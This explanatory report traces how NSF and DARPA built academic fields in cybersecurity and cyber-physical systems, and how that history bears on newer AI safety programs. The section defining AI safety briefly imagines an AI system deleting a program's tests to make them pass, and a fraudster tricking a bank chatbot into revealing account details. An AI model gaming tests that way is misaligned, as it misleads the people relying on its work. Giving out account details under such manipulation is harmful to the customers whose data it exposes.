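# What federal research programs reveal about building an academic field of AI safety

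## What does it mean for a government to build a research field?

Field-building is deliberate work to create a lasting research community around a set of problems, with people, funding, training and places to publish. Governments attempt it when they want research on a subject that few academics yet study. The US government does it mainly by paying universities. The most important agencies for computing are the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research through competitive grants, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military.

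US agencies have twice set out since 2000 to create academic communities around the trustworthiness of computers. They started with cybersecurity in 2001 and added cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense and control physical equipment, in 2006. AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm, is a more recent candidate for such an effort. NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023, partly with philanthropic money. In June 2026, DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, which will fund short university projects on making AI systems more understandable, controllable and secure.

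### The signs of a field

Many people can publish on a topic without it being a field. They may work on it only now and then, think of themselves as statisticians or electrical engineers, and leave when the funding moves elsewhere. There is no agreed threshold at which a topic becomes a field, but certain things tend to appear together when it does, and most can be counted, at least roughly.

| Sign | What to count | How the count can mislead |
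|---|---|---|
| Researchers who identify with the field | Faculty who name it as their specialty in job titles, web pages or surveys | The name can spread faster than the work |
| PhD students | Dissertations, and graduates who stay in the subject | Students often follow an adviser's grant and then leave |
| Courses | Universities that teach it, and textbooks | A course may depend on one enthusiast |
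| Conferences and journals | Regular venues and the papers they receive | A workshop attached to a bigger conference costs little to start |
| Shared problems | Definitions, test sets and open questions that separate groups use | A test set can stay popular after it stops being informative |
| Steady funding | Consecutive years in which a program made awards, and their value | One large year can look like growth |

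These signs take different amounts of time to appear. An agency can pay for a conference within a year, but a PhD usually takes five or six. A university that gives a professor tenure in a new subject commits itself for decades, and no agency can make that commitment for it. Faculty posts and graduates are therefore better evidence of a lasting field than papers or meetings, though they appear too late to guide a young program. Papers and self-descriptions are also the easiest signs to produce by relabelling, which means describing existing work in a new program's terms to win its funding.

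### How NSF chooses research

NSF runs no laboratories. According to its *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* (2024), NSF supplies about a quarter of federal support for basic research at universities and colleges. It expected to evaluate more than 46,500 proposals and make more than 12,900 awards in fiscal year 2024. Most of the awards are grants. The guide defines a grant as funding for work with a public purpose, where NSF neither acquires anything for its own use nor takes a substantial part in the research. Under a contract, the agency buys something it has specified, and the contractor must deliver it.

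The process usually starts with a solicitation, a published call for proposals that sets out topics, rules, award sizes and deadlines. The researcher who would lead the project, called the principal investigator (PI), writes a proposal, and the university submits it. A program officer, an NSF employee with expertise in the area, then picks outside experts (traditionally three to ten) to review it. They judge its intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and its broader impacts (its potential to benefit society) in separate written reviews, in a panel meeting, or both.

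The reviewers only advise the program officer, who weighs their opinions and recommends an award or a rejection to a division director. The division director normally gives the final scientific approval. This can take six months. Even after that, only a grants officer, on the business side of the agency, can commit federal funds. If a professor hires a student because of an encouraging call from a program officer, the university bears the risk.

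Program officers nonetheless have considerable influence over which subjects grow. They choose the reviewers, advise applicants before they apply and can suggest changes to a budget. They also assemble a portfolio, and NSF's rules allow it to consider factors beyond the reviews, including "capacity building in a new and promising research area". The same phrase appears in NSF's *Proposal Review and Processing*, from 2009. So an officer with two proposals of similar quality can properly prefer the one that would start a second group working on a neglected problem. The officer cannot create a budget for that problem, which requires agreement higher up and ultimately an appropriation from Congress.

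NSF loosened its review procedure in December 2025, after staff cuts and a 43-day government shutdown had left it with a backlog. Each full proposal now needs at least two reviews, and NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) allows NSF staff to supply a review. A staff memorandum, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), limits that option to the rare cases in which NSF can't find enough outside reviewers. The memorandum also lets program officers recommend an award without a panel discussion, and it removes the outside review requirement for workshops that cost up to $200,000. The workshop change matters for field-building because new programs often begin with a workshop.

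Other changes have moved authority upward. The memorandum requires the agency's Chief Science Officer to sign off on award recommendations, and in the same month the heads of NSF's research directorates began reporting to that officer (AERA, *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria*, 2026). In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed a rule for all agencies that would go much further, giving political appointees approval power over grants and letting agencies end active grants at any time based on their priorities (van Deelen, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*, 2026). NSF had drafted matching changes to its own rules but dropped them in the autumn. The White House rule is not final, and Congress has barred further action on it until December 11 (Knott, *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*, 2026). NSF has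 said it will return to the matter once the rule is final. NSF's current draft keeps the decision with scientists. Recommendations would go to a supervisory senior scientist with authority to commit program funds, according to comments from FASEB (2026), a federation of biological and biomedical societies.

People have long argued over whether reviewers or program officers make better funding choices, and nobody has settled it. The National Science Board, which oversees NSF, concluded in *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026) that competition with expert review is the best method, and that program officers should have more power to shape portfolios. The board was judging a system it is responsible for. Faherty (2026) asked dozens of scientists the same question for *New Science's Report on the NSF* and found plenty of theory but "little hard evidence for what works".

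A typical NSF grant in computing lasts three or four years. NSF's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025), the solicitation that now covers much of computer science, including cyber-physical systems, offers $280 million a year for 400 to 600 awards. Most projects get between $150,000 and $250,000 a year, roughly enough for part of a professor's time and a couple of students. Grant lengths may change, because in August 2026 NSF announced a mix of long awards for ambitious research and quick, short grants to test ideas.

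### How DARPA chooses research

At DARPA, a program manager defines a program before researchers submit proposals. According to DARPA's *Program Managers*, managers conceive a program, set its technical challenges and milestones, and oversee the work. They typically serve less than five years. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* describes a flat organization that relies on giving these temporary managers trust and autonomy. Managers still need their superiors' approval to start a program, and outside organizations carry out the research, mostly under contracts or similar agreements. But managers don't have to wait for a community of reviewers to agree that a subject matters, which is useful when that community doesn't exist yet.

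DARPA was even more informal in its early years. According to the Good Science Project, a manager and a researcher would talk an idea through until they agreed, and the proposal that followed was "essentially approved before it came through the door". The Competition in Contracting Act later pushed far more of DARPA's contracts into formal competition.

For field-building, the important difference between DARPA and NSF may be that DARPA's programs have end dates. According to DARPA's *Our Research*, about 100 managers ran roughly 250 programs in 2016, which lasted three to five years on average, and when a program concluded, DARPA moved its resources to other priorities. An NSF program can also end, but NSF can reissue the same solicitation year after year, so a young professor can reasonably plan a career around it. DARPA can quickly assemble researchers to work on a hard common problem,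 but unless another funder takes over, it is less suited to keeping them together for the ten or fifteen years it takes students to become professors with students of their own.

### From workshop to program

New NSF programs in computing have tended to follow a similar path. As an invented example, suppose that a dozen researchers in computer science, library science and materials science all worry about how to keep digital records readable for a century. They rarely meet, and they publish in different journals. One of them persuades an NSF program officer to pay $80,000 for a community workshop, where researchers agree on a research agenda. Sixty people come and settle on five problems and a name for the subject, digital longevity. A few of them write a report.

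The program officer takes the report to a committee of outside scientists that advises NSF on the direction of its programs. The committee cannot spend money, but its endorsement helps the officer's superiors argue, when they divide up the budget, that the demand comes from more than a dozen enthusiasts. A year later NSF publishes a solicitation offering $15 million in three-year awards of $600,000 each. It receives two hundred proposals, a fair number of them from people who had never used the phrase "digital longevity" before that spring. After panels review the proposals, NSF makes 25 awards, which together support about fifty PhD students.

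Each year the program holds a PI meeting, where grant holders compare results and students discover that other people work on their problem. By the third year some of them have founded a conference, which gives researchers a place to publish and a program committee that decides what counts as good work. The awards are now running out, but most of the students are still two or three years from finishing. If NSF issues the solicitation again, they will probably complete their dissertations on digital longevity. Otherwise, their advisers will look for money elsewhere, and many of the students will write dissertations on something else.

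Real programs skip or reorder steps, and the initiative can come from senior levels of government. AI Forge began with an instruction in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. DARPA (2026), a report on research challenges, drew on a workshop held in January 2026. The workshop's participants included eight frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and senior officials responsible for AI in the Department of War. Along with the report, NSF and DARPA released a request for information from universities. Agencies use such public notices to gather facts or views before committing money. According to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, each university had to send a single response approved by a senior official such as its provost. A forum of universities, companies and government representatives is then to fund and guide the projects. Companies therefore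 helped set the agenda and will help manage the research, whereas academics and program officers do most of both in the usual NSF sequence.

### Four research areas

Cybersecurity research is about protecting computers, networks and data from people who want to steal, spy or disrupt. It includes cryptography, finding flaws in software, detecting intruders and studying why users fall for fraudulent messages. Its distinctive difficulty is that attackers adapt to defenses.

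A cyber-physical system, such as a car, pacemaker or power grid, combines computing with physical processes. Researchers who study these systems have to account for friction, delay and worn parts as well as software. For example, a pacemaker fails if it computes the right pulse but delivers it a second late. The field's scope has widened over the years, and NSF's *Cyber-Physical System Foundations and Connected Communities (CPS)* now lists safe learning and mathematical methods for verifying systems that contain AI among its interests.

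AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm through failure, misuse or unintended goals. Alignment research is the part of it concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. If a programmer asks an AI system to make software pass its tests and the system deletes the tests, that is an alignment problem, because the system did not do what the programmer wanted even though nobody attacked it and no component broke. If a fraudster tricks a bank's chatbot into revealing account details, that is also an AI safety failure, but it could equally be classed as a cybersecurity problem. All these areas overlap in this way. A professor who proves that a drone's learned controller will never fly it into a wall might count as a cyber-physical researcher, an AI safety researcher or both, so any estimate of a field's size depends partly on who does the labelling.

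The overlap is also one reason to compare AI safety with the two older fields. All three study how engineered systems fail and how to prevent those failures. Each began with few academics, and the government tried to attract more through the same agencies and largely the same procedures. The most obvious difference is that a few companies hold the most capable AI models. A security researcher in 2001 could buy the software everyone else used and look for holes in it, and an engineering laboratory could buy a car and take it apart. A university today cannot afford to train a frontier model, and the company that owns one largely decides the terms on which university researchers can study it.

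## How did the US government set out to build academic cybersecurity?

On October 10, 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, the House Science Committee held a hearing on how to protect American computer networks. William Wulf, a computer scientist and president of the National Academy of Engineering, said that only 100 to 200 people were doing serious research on computer security, according to Nextgov's *More cybersecurity study 'crucial'*. He added that nobody had questioned the field's basic assumptions, which dated from the mainframe computers of the 1960s. One was that engineers should protect a system by putting a barrier around it, which left everything inside exposed to an attacker who got past the barrier. Wulf compared this assumption to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

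Wulf blamed the neglect partly on how the government divides responsibility. Route Fifty's *More money is needed for cybersecurity, researchers say* (2001) quotes him as saying, "There has never been a funding agency that believed it was responsible" for basic research on the subject. An agency that doesn't feel responsible for a field may fund a good project now and then, but it has little reason to worry about what happens to the researchers afterwards.

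Eugene Spafford, who directed a security research center at Purdue University, presented figures from colleagues at 23 universities, including some of the country's largest security programs. The universities averaged three or four computer science professors working on security and together had produced 20 security PhDs in three years. Only a fraction of those graduates wanted to become professors. (Nextgov reported 23 doctorates at 24 universities, so Spafford may have updated the survey before he spoke.) Outside two universities with large grants, each security professor had about $105,000 a year for research, enough for a few students, some travel and modest equipment.

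Funding was also unreliable. Some of Spafford's colleagues spent several years coming to understand a problem, and then the agency discontinued the program. In 2001 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offered $5 million for research on protecting critical infrastructure. It received 133 proposals and funded nine. By then the Senate had already removed the next year's money from its budget bill. Companies paid for some university work, but they usually wanted a prototype quickly and restricted what researchers could publish.

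More money would not have solved every problem on Spafford's list. Companies and agencies refused to share data about real attacks, and researchers had no test network large enough to try out defenses safely. Spafford had cut back his own work on computer forensics because he feared a lawsuit or arrest under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

Both witnesses belonged to the research community that would receive the money they were asking for, and nobody had properly counted its members. But the other estimates from the time are no larger. In June 2002 the committee's staff wrote that, according to experts, fewer than 100 Americans could do leading security research, when a single university's computer science department might have 60 professors.

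### A program that predated the attacks

NSF had already started a cybersecurity program before the hearing. It announced the program, Trusted Computing, on September 5, 2001, six days before the attacks. Carl Landwehr, who arrived that autumn to run it, recounts its history in his introduction to the panel discussion *Looking Backwards (and Forwards)* (Landwehr, Reiter and colleagues, 2023). Kamal Abdali and Helen Gill organized the program and wrote its call for proposals, working under Růžena Bajcsy, the head of NSF's computing directorate. NSF had previously supported some cryptography research, but Landwehr calls this program its first direct move into what people now call cybersecurity.

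Trusted Computing was a small program. It added $5 million to the roughly $20 million a year that NSF was already spending on security research through other programs. In April 2002, George Strawn, the acting head of NSF's computing directorate, told a Senate subcommittee that NSF had received about 120 proposals requesting more than $80 million. Reviewers considered almost half of them worth funding and about a tenth "highly competitive", and Strawn expected to fund a share closer to a tenth than a half (Strawn 2002, in *Homeland Security and the Technology Sector*). Landwehr remembers about 140 proposals and 37 awards. If that is right, NSF funded about a quarter of the proposals, with an average award of less than $135,000.

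Strawn told the senators that the small number of professors doing security research was perhaps the most important problem to solve. Graduate students in computing usually work on a professor's grant, so with few security professors there are few places for students, and universities produce few new PhDs. Universities then have too few people to hire as professors or to teach the courses. Scholarships alone can't solve this, because a student with a scholarship still needs a supervisor. The quickest solution is to persuade professors in neighboring subjects to work on security, which Strawn hoped Trusted Computing would do.

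The response suggests that there were people to persuade. By Wulf's estimate, 120 proposals would be roughly one for every one or two serious security researchers in the country. Either a remarkable share of the field applied, or many of the applicants were people Wulf would not have counted. If reviewers were right that almost half the proposals deserved funding, a lack of money was holding the field back, as well as the shortage of professors.

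### What the attacks changed

The attacks had their clearest effect in Congress. After its October hearings the Science Committee approved a cybersecurity research bill, and the House passed it by 400 votes to 12. The staff's background paper in the House Committee on Science's *Homeland Security* (2003), the record of a hearing in June 2002, lists the four failings that the bill was meant to correct:

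- The government had long spent too little on a subject in which companies had little incentive to invest.
- No agency was responsible for keeping the research healthy.
- What research there was had been incremental, and the basic approaches had not changed for decades.
- A field with little money and few researchers did not attract students, which kept it small.

This diagnosis came largely from the researchers themselves. The staff also acknowledged that several commissions had already described the weaknesses of computer networks and asked for more research. Congress became willing to act on that advice because of an attack that had nothing to do with computers.

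President George W. Bush signed the Cyber Security Research and Development Act in November 2002. It authorized $903 million over five years for NSF and NIST. As the lead agency for cybersecurity research, NSF was to expand its grants, set up research centers, help universities build degree programs, and pay for fellowships. NIST was to fund partnerships between universities and companies, fellowships for recent PhDs, and a program for senior researchers in other fields who wanted to move into security. That last program most directly addressed the shortage of professors that Strawn had described.

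But the $903 million was an authorization, which sets up programs and states how much Congress may later give them. Agencies can spend only what Congress appropriates, normally through annual spending bills that other committees write, so the Science Committee could not provide the money itself. In fiscal year 2003, NSF's cybersecurity research programs received $28 million of the $47 million authorized, according to the House Committee on Science's *Cyber Security Research and Development* (2003). NIST could not start its partnership grants, and the administration's next budget requested nothing for the senior researchers. Appropriations never reached the authorized levels, according to the National Research Council's *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (2007).

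The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, complained at a hearing in May 2003 that agencies had neither requested nor set aside enough money to carry out the Act. Ralph Hall, the senior member from the minority party, was less sure that money should come first. He said there was little real data on the size of the threat, which made it hard to know how much research the country needed.

Hall was talking about the threat, but the figures on the research community were not much better. The staff paper for the same hearing cites NSF for the claim that only about seven people a year received a PhD in cybersecurity. Spafford had found the same rate at the 23 universities he surveyed, so someone may have turned his partial count into a national total.

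### DARPA's retreat

DARPA had been paying for security research on a much larger scale than NSF, which qualifies Wulf's complaint that no agency felt responsible. In *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Sastry (2003), an engineering professor who ran DARPA's Information Technology Office from 1999 to 2001, told Congress that the agency's work had gone through three generations. The first tried to keep intruders out, for instance with cryptography and controls on who could use a system. The second tried to detect intruders who got in and limit the damage. The third, still under way in 2003, aimed to keep a system working during a successful attack.

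This work was growing at DARPA well before 2001, and for a while the agency did much of what a field needs from a funder. According to the National Research Council, DARPA started an information security program in 1994 and expanded it in 1999. It then ran six programs on subjects such as networks that keep operating after an intrusion, and between 2000 and 2003 it sponsored three conferences where researchers presented their results.

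DARPA then cut back its unclassified security research. Sastry put spending at close to $100 million in 2000, while the House committee's staff put it at about $90 million that year and $30 million in 2003. The committee's staff attributed part of the drop to a shift toward classified research on offensive information warfare, and noted that DARPA had never supported security research steadily. The six programs that followed the 1999 expansion had all ended by early 2005. DARPA started one new unclassified security program in 2004, but planned to run it for only 18 months. Many of the DARPA staff who had worked on security left, and the agency did not replace them.

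The sharpest criticism came from the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee (PITAC), a panel of experts from universities and companies. PITAC wrote in *Cyber Security* (2005) that DARPA had once used much of its budget for unclassified research with a horizon of more than five years, which had helped create a community of scholars. By fiscal year 2004, very little, if any, of DARPA's security money was going to fundamental research. PITAC could not determine DARPA's exact total for security, which government data put between $40 million and $150 million.

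Classified research does little to build an academic field. Most professors have no security clearance, and many universities consider secret work incompatible with their purpose. A PhD student can't start an academic career with results that nobody is allowed to publish. Companies generally can't use classified methods in commercial products, even though the armed forces depend heavily on commercial software and networks. Short projects cause a different problem because, while they may produce a useful tool, they leave students little room to work on something that could take five years and fail.

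DARPA's defenders could reply that its job is to serve the military, which had urgent needs. Sastry thought it understandable that the Department of Defense had other priorities. He wanted civilian agencies to take over the longer-term work, much as NSF had taken over DARPA's early computer network and helped it grow into the internet. But he thought the military would harm itself by cutting its unclassified research very far. PITAC said DARPA was now relying on NSF-supported researchers for the fundamental advances it needed.

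NSF did not have enough money to take over. Its security research budget rose from about $20 million a year before the attacks to $28 million in fiscal year 2003, while DARPA's unclassified spending fell by about $60 million. DARPA also paid companies and government laboratories, so universities did not lose the whole difference. Even so, total funding for open research probably fell in the years when Congress was most worried about cybersecurity. In 2003 the Department of Defense also ended a program, started in 2000, that paid for recent PhDs from other fields to join security projects.

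The National Research Council saw no significant change in DARPA's approach by 2007. DARPA's cybersecurity budget did recover, and the agency requested $113.6 million for its main security project for fiscal year 2010, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Cyber Security R&D* (2009). The work included secure wireless networks for troops and ways to check whether a chip from an untrusted factory contained anything extra. Some university researchers may have benefited, but the projects focused on military equipment.

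### A target of doubling the field

PITAC set the clearest target for building academic cybersecurity in February 2005, when its report recommended at least doubling the civilian fundamental research community by the end of the decade. After studying the subject for almost a year, the panel estimated that American universities employed fewer than 250 active cybersecurity specialists, many of whom lacked either formal training or much professional experience in the field.

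PITAC's estimate of 250 is higher than Wulf's 100 to 200, but this doesn't show that the field had grown, because PITAC was estimating the number of active specialists at universities, while Wulf was talking about people who did serious research. Neither published a list of names. That also made PITAC's target of doubling the number hard to check, since it knew the starting number only roughly.

The panel explained that researchers usually make progress on a topic only when enough of them work on it, so a small community has to leave some topics alone. A small community also has fewer conferences and journals, and it can't teach all the undergraduate and master's students employers want to hire.

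PITAC blamed funding that was both too small and too unstable, and treated these as separate problems. Even a large program gives researchers little reason to change specialties if it might disappear in three years. The panel also recommended sabbaticals and similar support for people moving in from other fields, who are at a disadvantage in grant competitions because they have no record of work in the new subject.

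Its main financial recommendation was to give NSF another $90 million a year for fundamental research in civilian cybersecurity. PITAC based this on the first year of Cyber Trust, the larger program that had followed Trusted Computing:

| Cyber Trust, fiscal year 2004 | |
|---|---|
| Proposals received | 390 |
| Awards made | 32 |
| Total value of awards | $31 million |
| Share of proposals funded | 8% |
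| Share of requested money awarded | 6% |
| Share of proposals that reviewers judged worth supporting | At least 25% |

The success rate across NSF was about three times as high. PITAC concluded that Cyber Trust could spend four times its budget on high-quality research, which is where the extra $90 million comes from. The figures are roughly consistent. If $31 million was 6% of what applicants requested, they requested about $500 million, and a quarter of that is about $130 million, roughly four times what NSF awarded.

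This calculation shows that good proposals were going unfunded, which is better evidence than a researcher's general complaint about money. It doesn't show how much security research the country needed, because reviewers in most fields would approve more proposals than their agency can pay for. PITAC noted that NSF's computing directorate as a whole could fund only 16% of its proposals, so it recommended against taking the $90 million from the directorate's other research, some of which also helps security. Better programming languages, for example, can prevent mistakes that attackers exploit.

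Members of PITAC also had a stake in the field's growth. Spafford sat on the subcommittee that prepared the report, and Bajcsy, who had headed the NSF directorate when it started Trusted Computing, was a member of the full panel. They knew the subject well, but the report was partly a case from within the field for its own expansion. NSF's spending on cybersecurity research grew over the next two years but stayed below the level PITAC had recommended.

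### From Cyber Trust to SaTC

NSF has run a dedicated cybersecurity program under one name or another since 2001.

| Program | When it began | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Computing | September 2001 | Work by NSF staff before the attacks |
| Cyber Trust | Fiscal year 2004 | The 2002 Act, which Congress passed after the attacks |
| Trustworthy Computing | By 2009 | NSF developed it from Cyber Trust |
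| Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) | About 2012 | NSF brought in more disciplines |
| Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0) | December 2024 | NSF revised SaTC, drawing on federal plans and a statement by researchers |

The attacks and the law that followed led to the change from Trusted Computing to Cyber Trust, which raised the dedicated program's budget from $5 million to more than $25 million. But Trusted Computing already had a call for proposals, a program officer and many applications for Cyber Trust to build on. Most of the later changes look like ordinary revisions by program officers and researchers.

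Cyber Trust paid for individual projects and, at first, for larger centers that joined several universities. NSF announced two centers in September 2004. One studied how worms spread across the internet and how to stop them, and the other modeled interactions within networks to find better defenses. In August 2005 it announced two more, on electronic voting and on protecting the power grid. Such centers typically ran for five years and received between $1.5 million and $4 million a year.

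NSF soon stopped funding new centers, leaving them out of its call for proposals for fiscal year 2006. Karl Levitt, who managed Cyber Trust, told the National Research Council that about 12% of proposals succeeded that year, and that NSF reached even that rate only by making no center awards and giving researchers much less than they requested. In 2007 the rate rose to 20%, mostly because the budget increased but also because there were still no new centers.

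Choosing between centers and small projects was difficult for a program trying to build a field. A center gives a group of students and professors five years to work on a common problem, and it can bring in people from other disciplines. But the cheapest center cost as much per year as ten of the program's smallest projects, each of which might establish a security researcher at a university that had none. When NSF rejected more than nine in ten applicants, as it did in 2004, it risked discouraging the newcomers it wanted to attract.

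NSF funded the best-known center, the Team for Research in Ubiquitous Secure Technology (TRUST), through its Science and Technology Centers program rather than through Cyber Trust. Under the plan Sastry had presented to Congress in 2003, the University of California, Berkeley, would lead a group that included Stanford, Cornell, Vanderbilt and Carnegie Mellon. Computer scientists would work with economists and social scientists on protecting systems such as power and telephone networks.

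Agencies also provided some of the shared equipment and data that Spafford had said were missing in 2001. NSF and the Department of Homeland Security jointly funded a large test network where researchers could experiment with attacks and defenses. The department also set up a protected collection of network data for testing research prototypes. These resources were useful to people outside the centers, and a single university could hardly have built them.

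By 2009 Cyber Trust had become Trustworthy Computing, with a planned budget of $67 million for the following fiscal year. SaTC then drew in NSF directorates beyond computing, which let the program support a psychologist studying why people choose bad passwords as well as a mathematician working on encryption. Half a dozen directorates took part in the program's anniversary meeting in June 2022. Landwehr and colleagues report that a search found more than 1,000 active awards, worth nearly $400 million over their full terms.

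Four NSF directorates support the current version, SaTC 2.0, but the Engineering Directorate, which took part in earlier rounds, no longer does, according to Wayne State University's *NSF Releases Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace 2.0 Solicitation*. The call for proposals, NSF's *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, offers $60 million a year for about 75 awards. A research project can receive up to $1.2 million over as many as four years. One of the call's five main topics is the relationship between cybersecurity and AI.

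SaTC 2.0 was still open in October 2026, and NSF (2024) lists January 25, 2027, as the next target date for proposals. But the program has not accepted proposals for education projects since July 2025. NSF now directs those applicants to other programs, including one that supports students who agree to work for the government in AI or cybersecurity after they graduate.

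## How did a series of workshops become the NSF program on cyber-physical systems?

NSF's program on cyber-physical systems resulted from a series of studies and workshops, some run by NSF and others by several agencies together, according to NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) Solicitation Frequently Asked Questions*. It had no equivalent of the national emergency and act of Congress that preceded the growth of NSF's cybersecurity program. ICCPS's *Related Workshops*, a list from the field's conference, begins with a meeting in December 2003. NSF published the program's first full solicitation, NSF 08-611, almost five years later.

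| Date and place | Step | Organizers or sponsors | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2003, Cancún | Workshop at the Real-Time Systems Symposium | Academics in real-time computing | A research agenda and a core of organizers |
| June 2–3, 2005, Philadelphia | Workshop on medical devices | A group of federal agencies | Research needs from health care |
| October 5–6, 2006, Alexandria, Virginia | Workshop on aviation software | NSF, NASA, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Federal Aviation Administration | The problem of certifying flight software |
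| October 16–17, 2006, Austin | Workshop on cyber-physical systems | NSF | A common name and a general agenda |
| November 8–9, 2006, Pittsburgh | Workshop on industrial control | NSF, NIST and the National Security Agency | The problem of controlling power grids and similar networks |
| November 30–December 1, 2006, Alexandria, Virginia | Workshop on software platforms | The same group of federal agencies | A case for rebuilding the underlying software |
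| August 2007 | Report on federal computing research | The president's science advisers | Recognition as a national priority |
| April 24–25, 2008, St. Louis | CPS Summit | NSF | Advice on the shape of a program |
| 2008 | First solicitation | NSF's computing and engineering directorates | About $30 million for research |

### The Cancún agenda

Real-time computing is the study of programs that must respond by a deadline, such as the software that fires an airbag. Researchers in this specialty met in Cancún during their annual symposium and contributed to a white paper. Four professors, John Stankovic, Insup Lee, Aloysius Mok and Raj Rajkumar, later turned it into a magazine article, *Opportunities and Obligations for Physical Computing Systems* (2005). They predicted that cheap sensors and wireless networks would connect computers to the physical world, with effects that might rival the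 internet's. Their examples included homes that monitor elderly residents, and sensors that aircraft scatter over a disaster area to find survivors.

The article argued that nobody knew how to build such systems reliably. Structural engineers use mathematics to check a design before construction starts, but programmers of embedded software, the software inside machines, mostly worked by trial and error. Often only the original designer understood how the whole system behaved. The article called for better mathematical models, ways to combine separately designed parts, and methods for certifying that a finished system meets its requirements.

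The paper described what its writers wanted to study, but not what the research would cost or who would do it. It also didn't use the term "cyber-physical". But its acknowledgments name 18 contributors besides the four authors, and many of these people went on to organize the later meetings.

### The same problems in several industries

Each of the next workshops dealt with one industry. The High Confidence Software and Systems Coordinating Group, a committee of federal agencies, arranged them to assess what research the country needed. *From Vision to Reality* (Gill, 2008) lists 14 member and cooperating agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration, which must decide whether a medical device or an aircraft is safe enough to use. A small planning meeting usually came first, and a national meeting followed seven to eleven months later to draw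 up a research road map.

The industries had similar complaints. Hospitals wanted monitors and pumps that could work together safely. Aircraft makers faced expensive certification, and every change required more of it. In electricity grids, protective devices reacted to local conditions without coordinating, and Gill cites the 2003 blackouts in North America and Europe as examples of failures that spread. Participants in the workshop on software platforms then asked what would have to change before engineers could safely build such systems on ordinary commercial software.

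The Austin workshop was the first in this sequence to treat all of this as one subject. Rajkumar and Insup Lee chaired it and Mok handled the local arrangements, so three of the 2005 article's four authors ran the workshop. CPS-VO's *NSF Workshop on Cyber-Physical Systems*, a page on the online hub that NSF later funded, lists speakers from General Motors, Ford and Microsoft as well as universities. Three of the five working groups covered applications, such as transportation, and the other two covered shared infrastructure and scientific foundations.

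Edward Lee's position paper for the workshop, *Cyber-Physical Systems* (2006), gave a reason to think the industries' problems had a common cause. Physical processes take time and many happen at once, but the standard abstractions of computing leave out both facts. Most programming languages, for example, offer no way to specify that an answer must arrive within ten milliseconds. Engineers working on car brakes or insulin pumps therefore have to test the timing on the actual hardware, and may have to test it again if they replace a chip.

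### Helen Gill and her colleagues

Helen Gill, a program officer in NSF's computing directorate and co-chair of the interagency group, connected most of these efforts. She had helped start NSF's Trusted Computing program in 2001. She co-sponsored the Austin workshop for NSF and spoke at its opening, did the same at the 2008 Summit, and became the directorate's contact for the first solicitation. Her interagency post let her collect problems from agencies that regulated or bought these systems and bring them to researchers who might not otherwise have met a certification official.

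She had partners in the engineering directorate. Kishan Baheti, a program officer, and Usha Varshney, a division director, were among the Austin workshop's sponsors. Scott Midkiff gave opening remarks there and later co-sponsored the Summit. The two directorates were therefore working together about two years before they published a joint solicitation.

NSF also began offering money for cyber-physical systems research before it had a dedicated program. In fiscal year 2007 it added the topic as an exploratory theme in an existing computing program, and in 2008 it expanded the theme into two parts, one for basic technology and one for experiments. Researchers could therefore apply for funding while NSF considered the larger proposal.

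Gill also made an economic case. In her 2008 talk, she cited a study for the European Commission that put electronics at 16% of the cost of a car in 1990 and 52% in 2003. She added that Europe planned to spend €3 billion on embedded systems between 2007 and 2013, about half of it private money. This argument gave officials outside computer science a reason to care about the subject, though it doesn't show that university research would help American manufacturers.

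### Jeannette Wing's argument

Jeannette Wing, who headed NSF's computing directorate, made the intellectual case for a single program. *Cyber-Physical Systems Research Charge* (Wing, 2008), her opening talk at the Summit, has a diagram with fundamental research in the middle of a ring of industries that includes cars, aircraft, medicine, energy and finance. Researchers would study problems in some of these industries, work out the general principles behind them, and apply those principles in industries where nobody had yet tried them.

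Suppose a group studying hospital pumps finds a way to prove that two devices from different manufacturers won't interfere with each other. If the proof depends only on how the devices exchange messages and how long the messages take, a carmaker might also use it to connect brakes and steering from different suppliers. Under Wing's model, NSF should prefer this more general result to a proof that depends on the chemistry of one drug and so helps only the hospital.

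NSF turned this into a test for applicants. A robotics proposal, for example, qualified as cyber-physical research only if it combined computing with the physical system and produced ideas that were also useful elsewhere, such as in transportation or the power grid. A proposal that dealt only with how robots move belonged in one of the agency's regular programs.

The model let NSF avoid paying for the same research once for each industry, and NSF didn't have to compete with Boeing or Ford at building products. But the model would work only if important common principles existed and researchers could find them. Gill told a workshop on transportation in November 2008 to look for the "60% common" science and technology, which left a good deal that would be specific to cars, trains or aircraft. NSF called the common core "missing" in its solicitation, and six years later it still was, at least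 in part. In *Cyber Physical Systems* (2014), Marzullo, the NSF division director then responsible for the program, reported great strides in areas such as control and verification, but said that a mature engineering discipline was still a long way off.

### The advisers' report and the Summit

In August 2007 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published *Leadership Under Challenge*, a review of federal computing research. It recommended making computer systems connected with the physical world a top priority for federal research money, according to ICCPS's *CPS Readings*. Wing called this the country's "#1 Priority" in her slides at the Summit. Gill reported more exactly that the advisers had named eight priority areas and put cyber-physical systems in the highest group of four, with software, digital data and networking.

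The report probably helped NSF's staff win support for a program, and NSF cited it prominently in the solicitation. But NSF had held the Austin workshop and opened its exploratory theme before the report came out, so the report can't have been the origin of the idea. In cybersecurity, NSF staff had similarly designed Trusted Computing before politicians took an interest.

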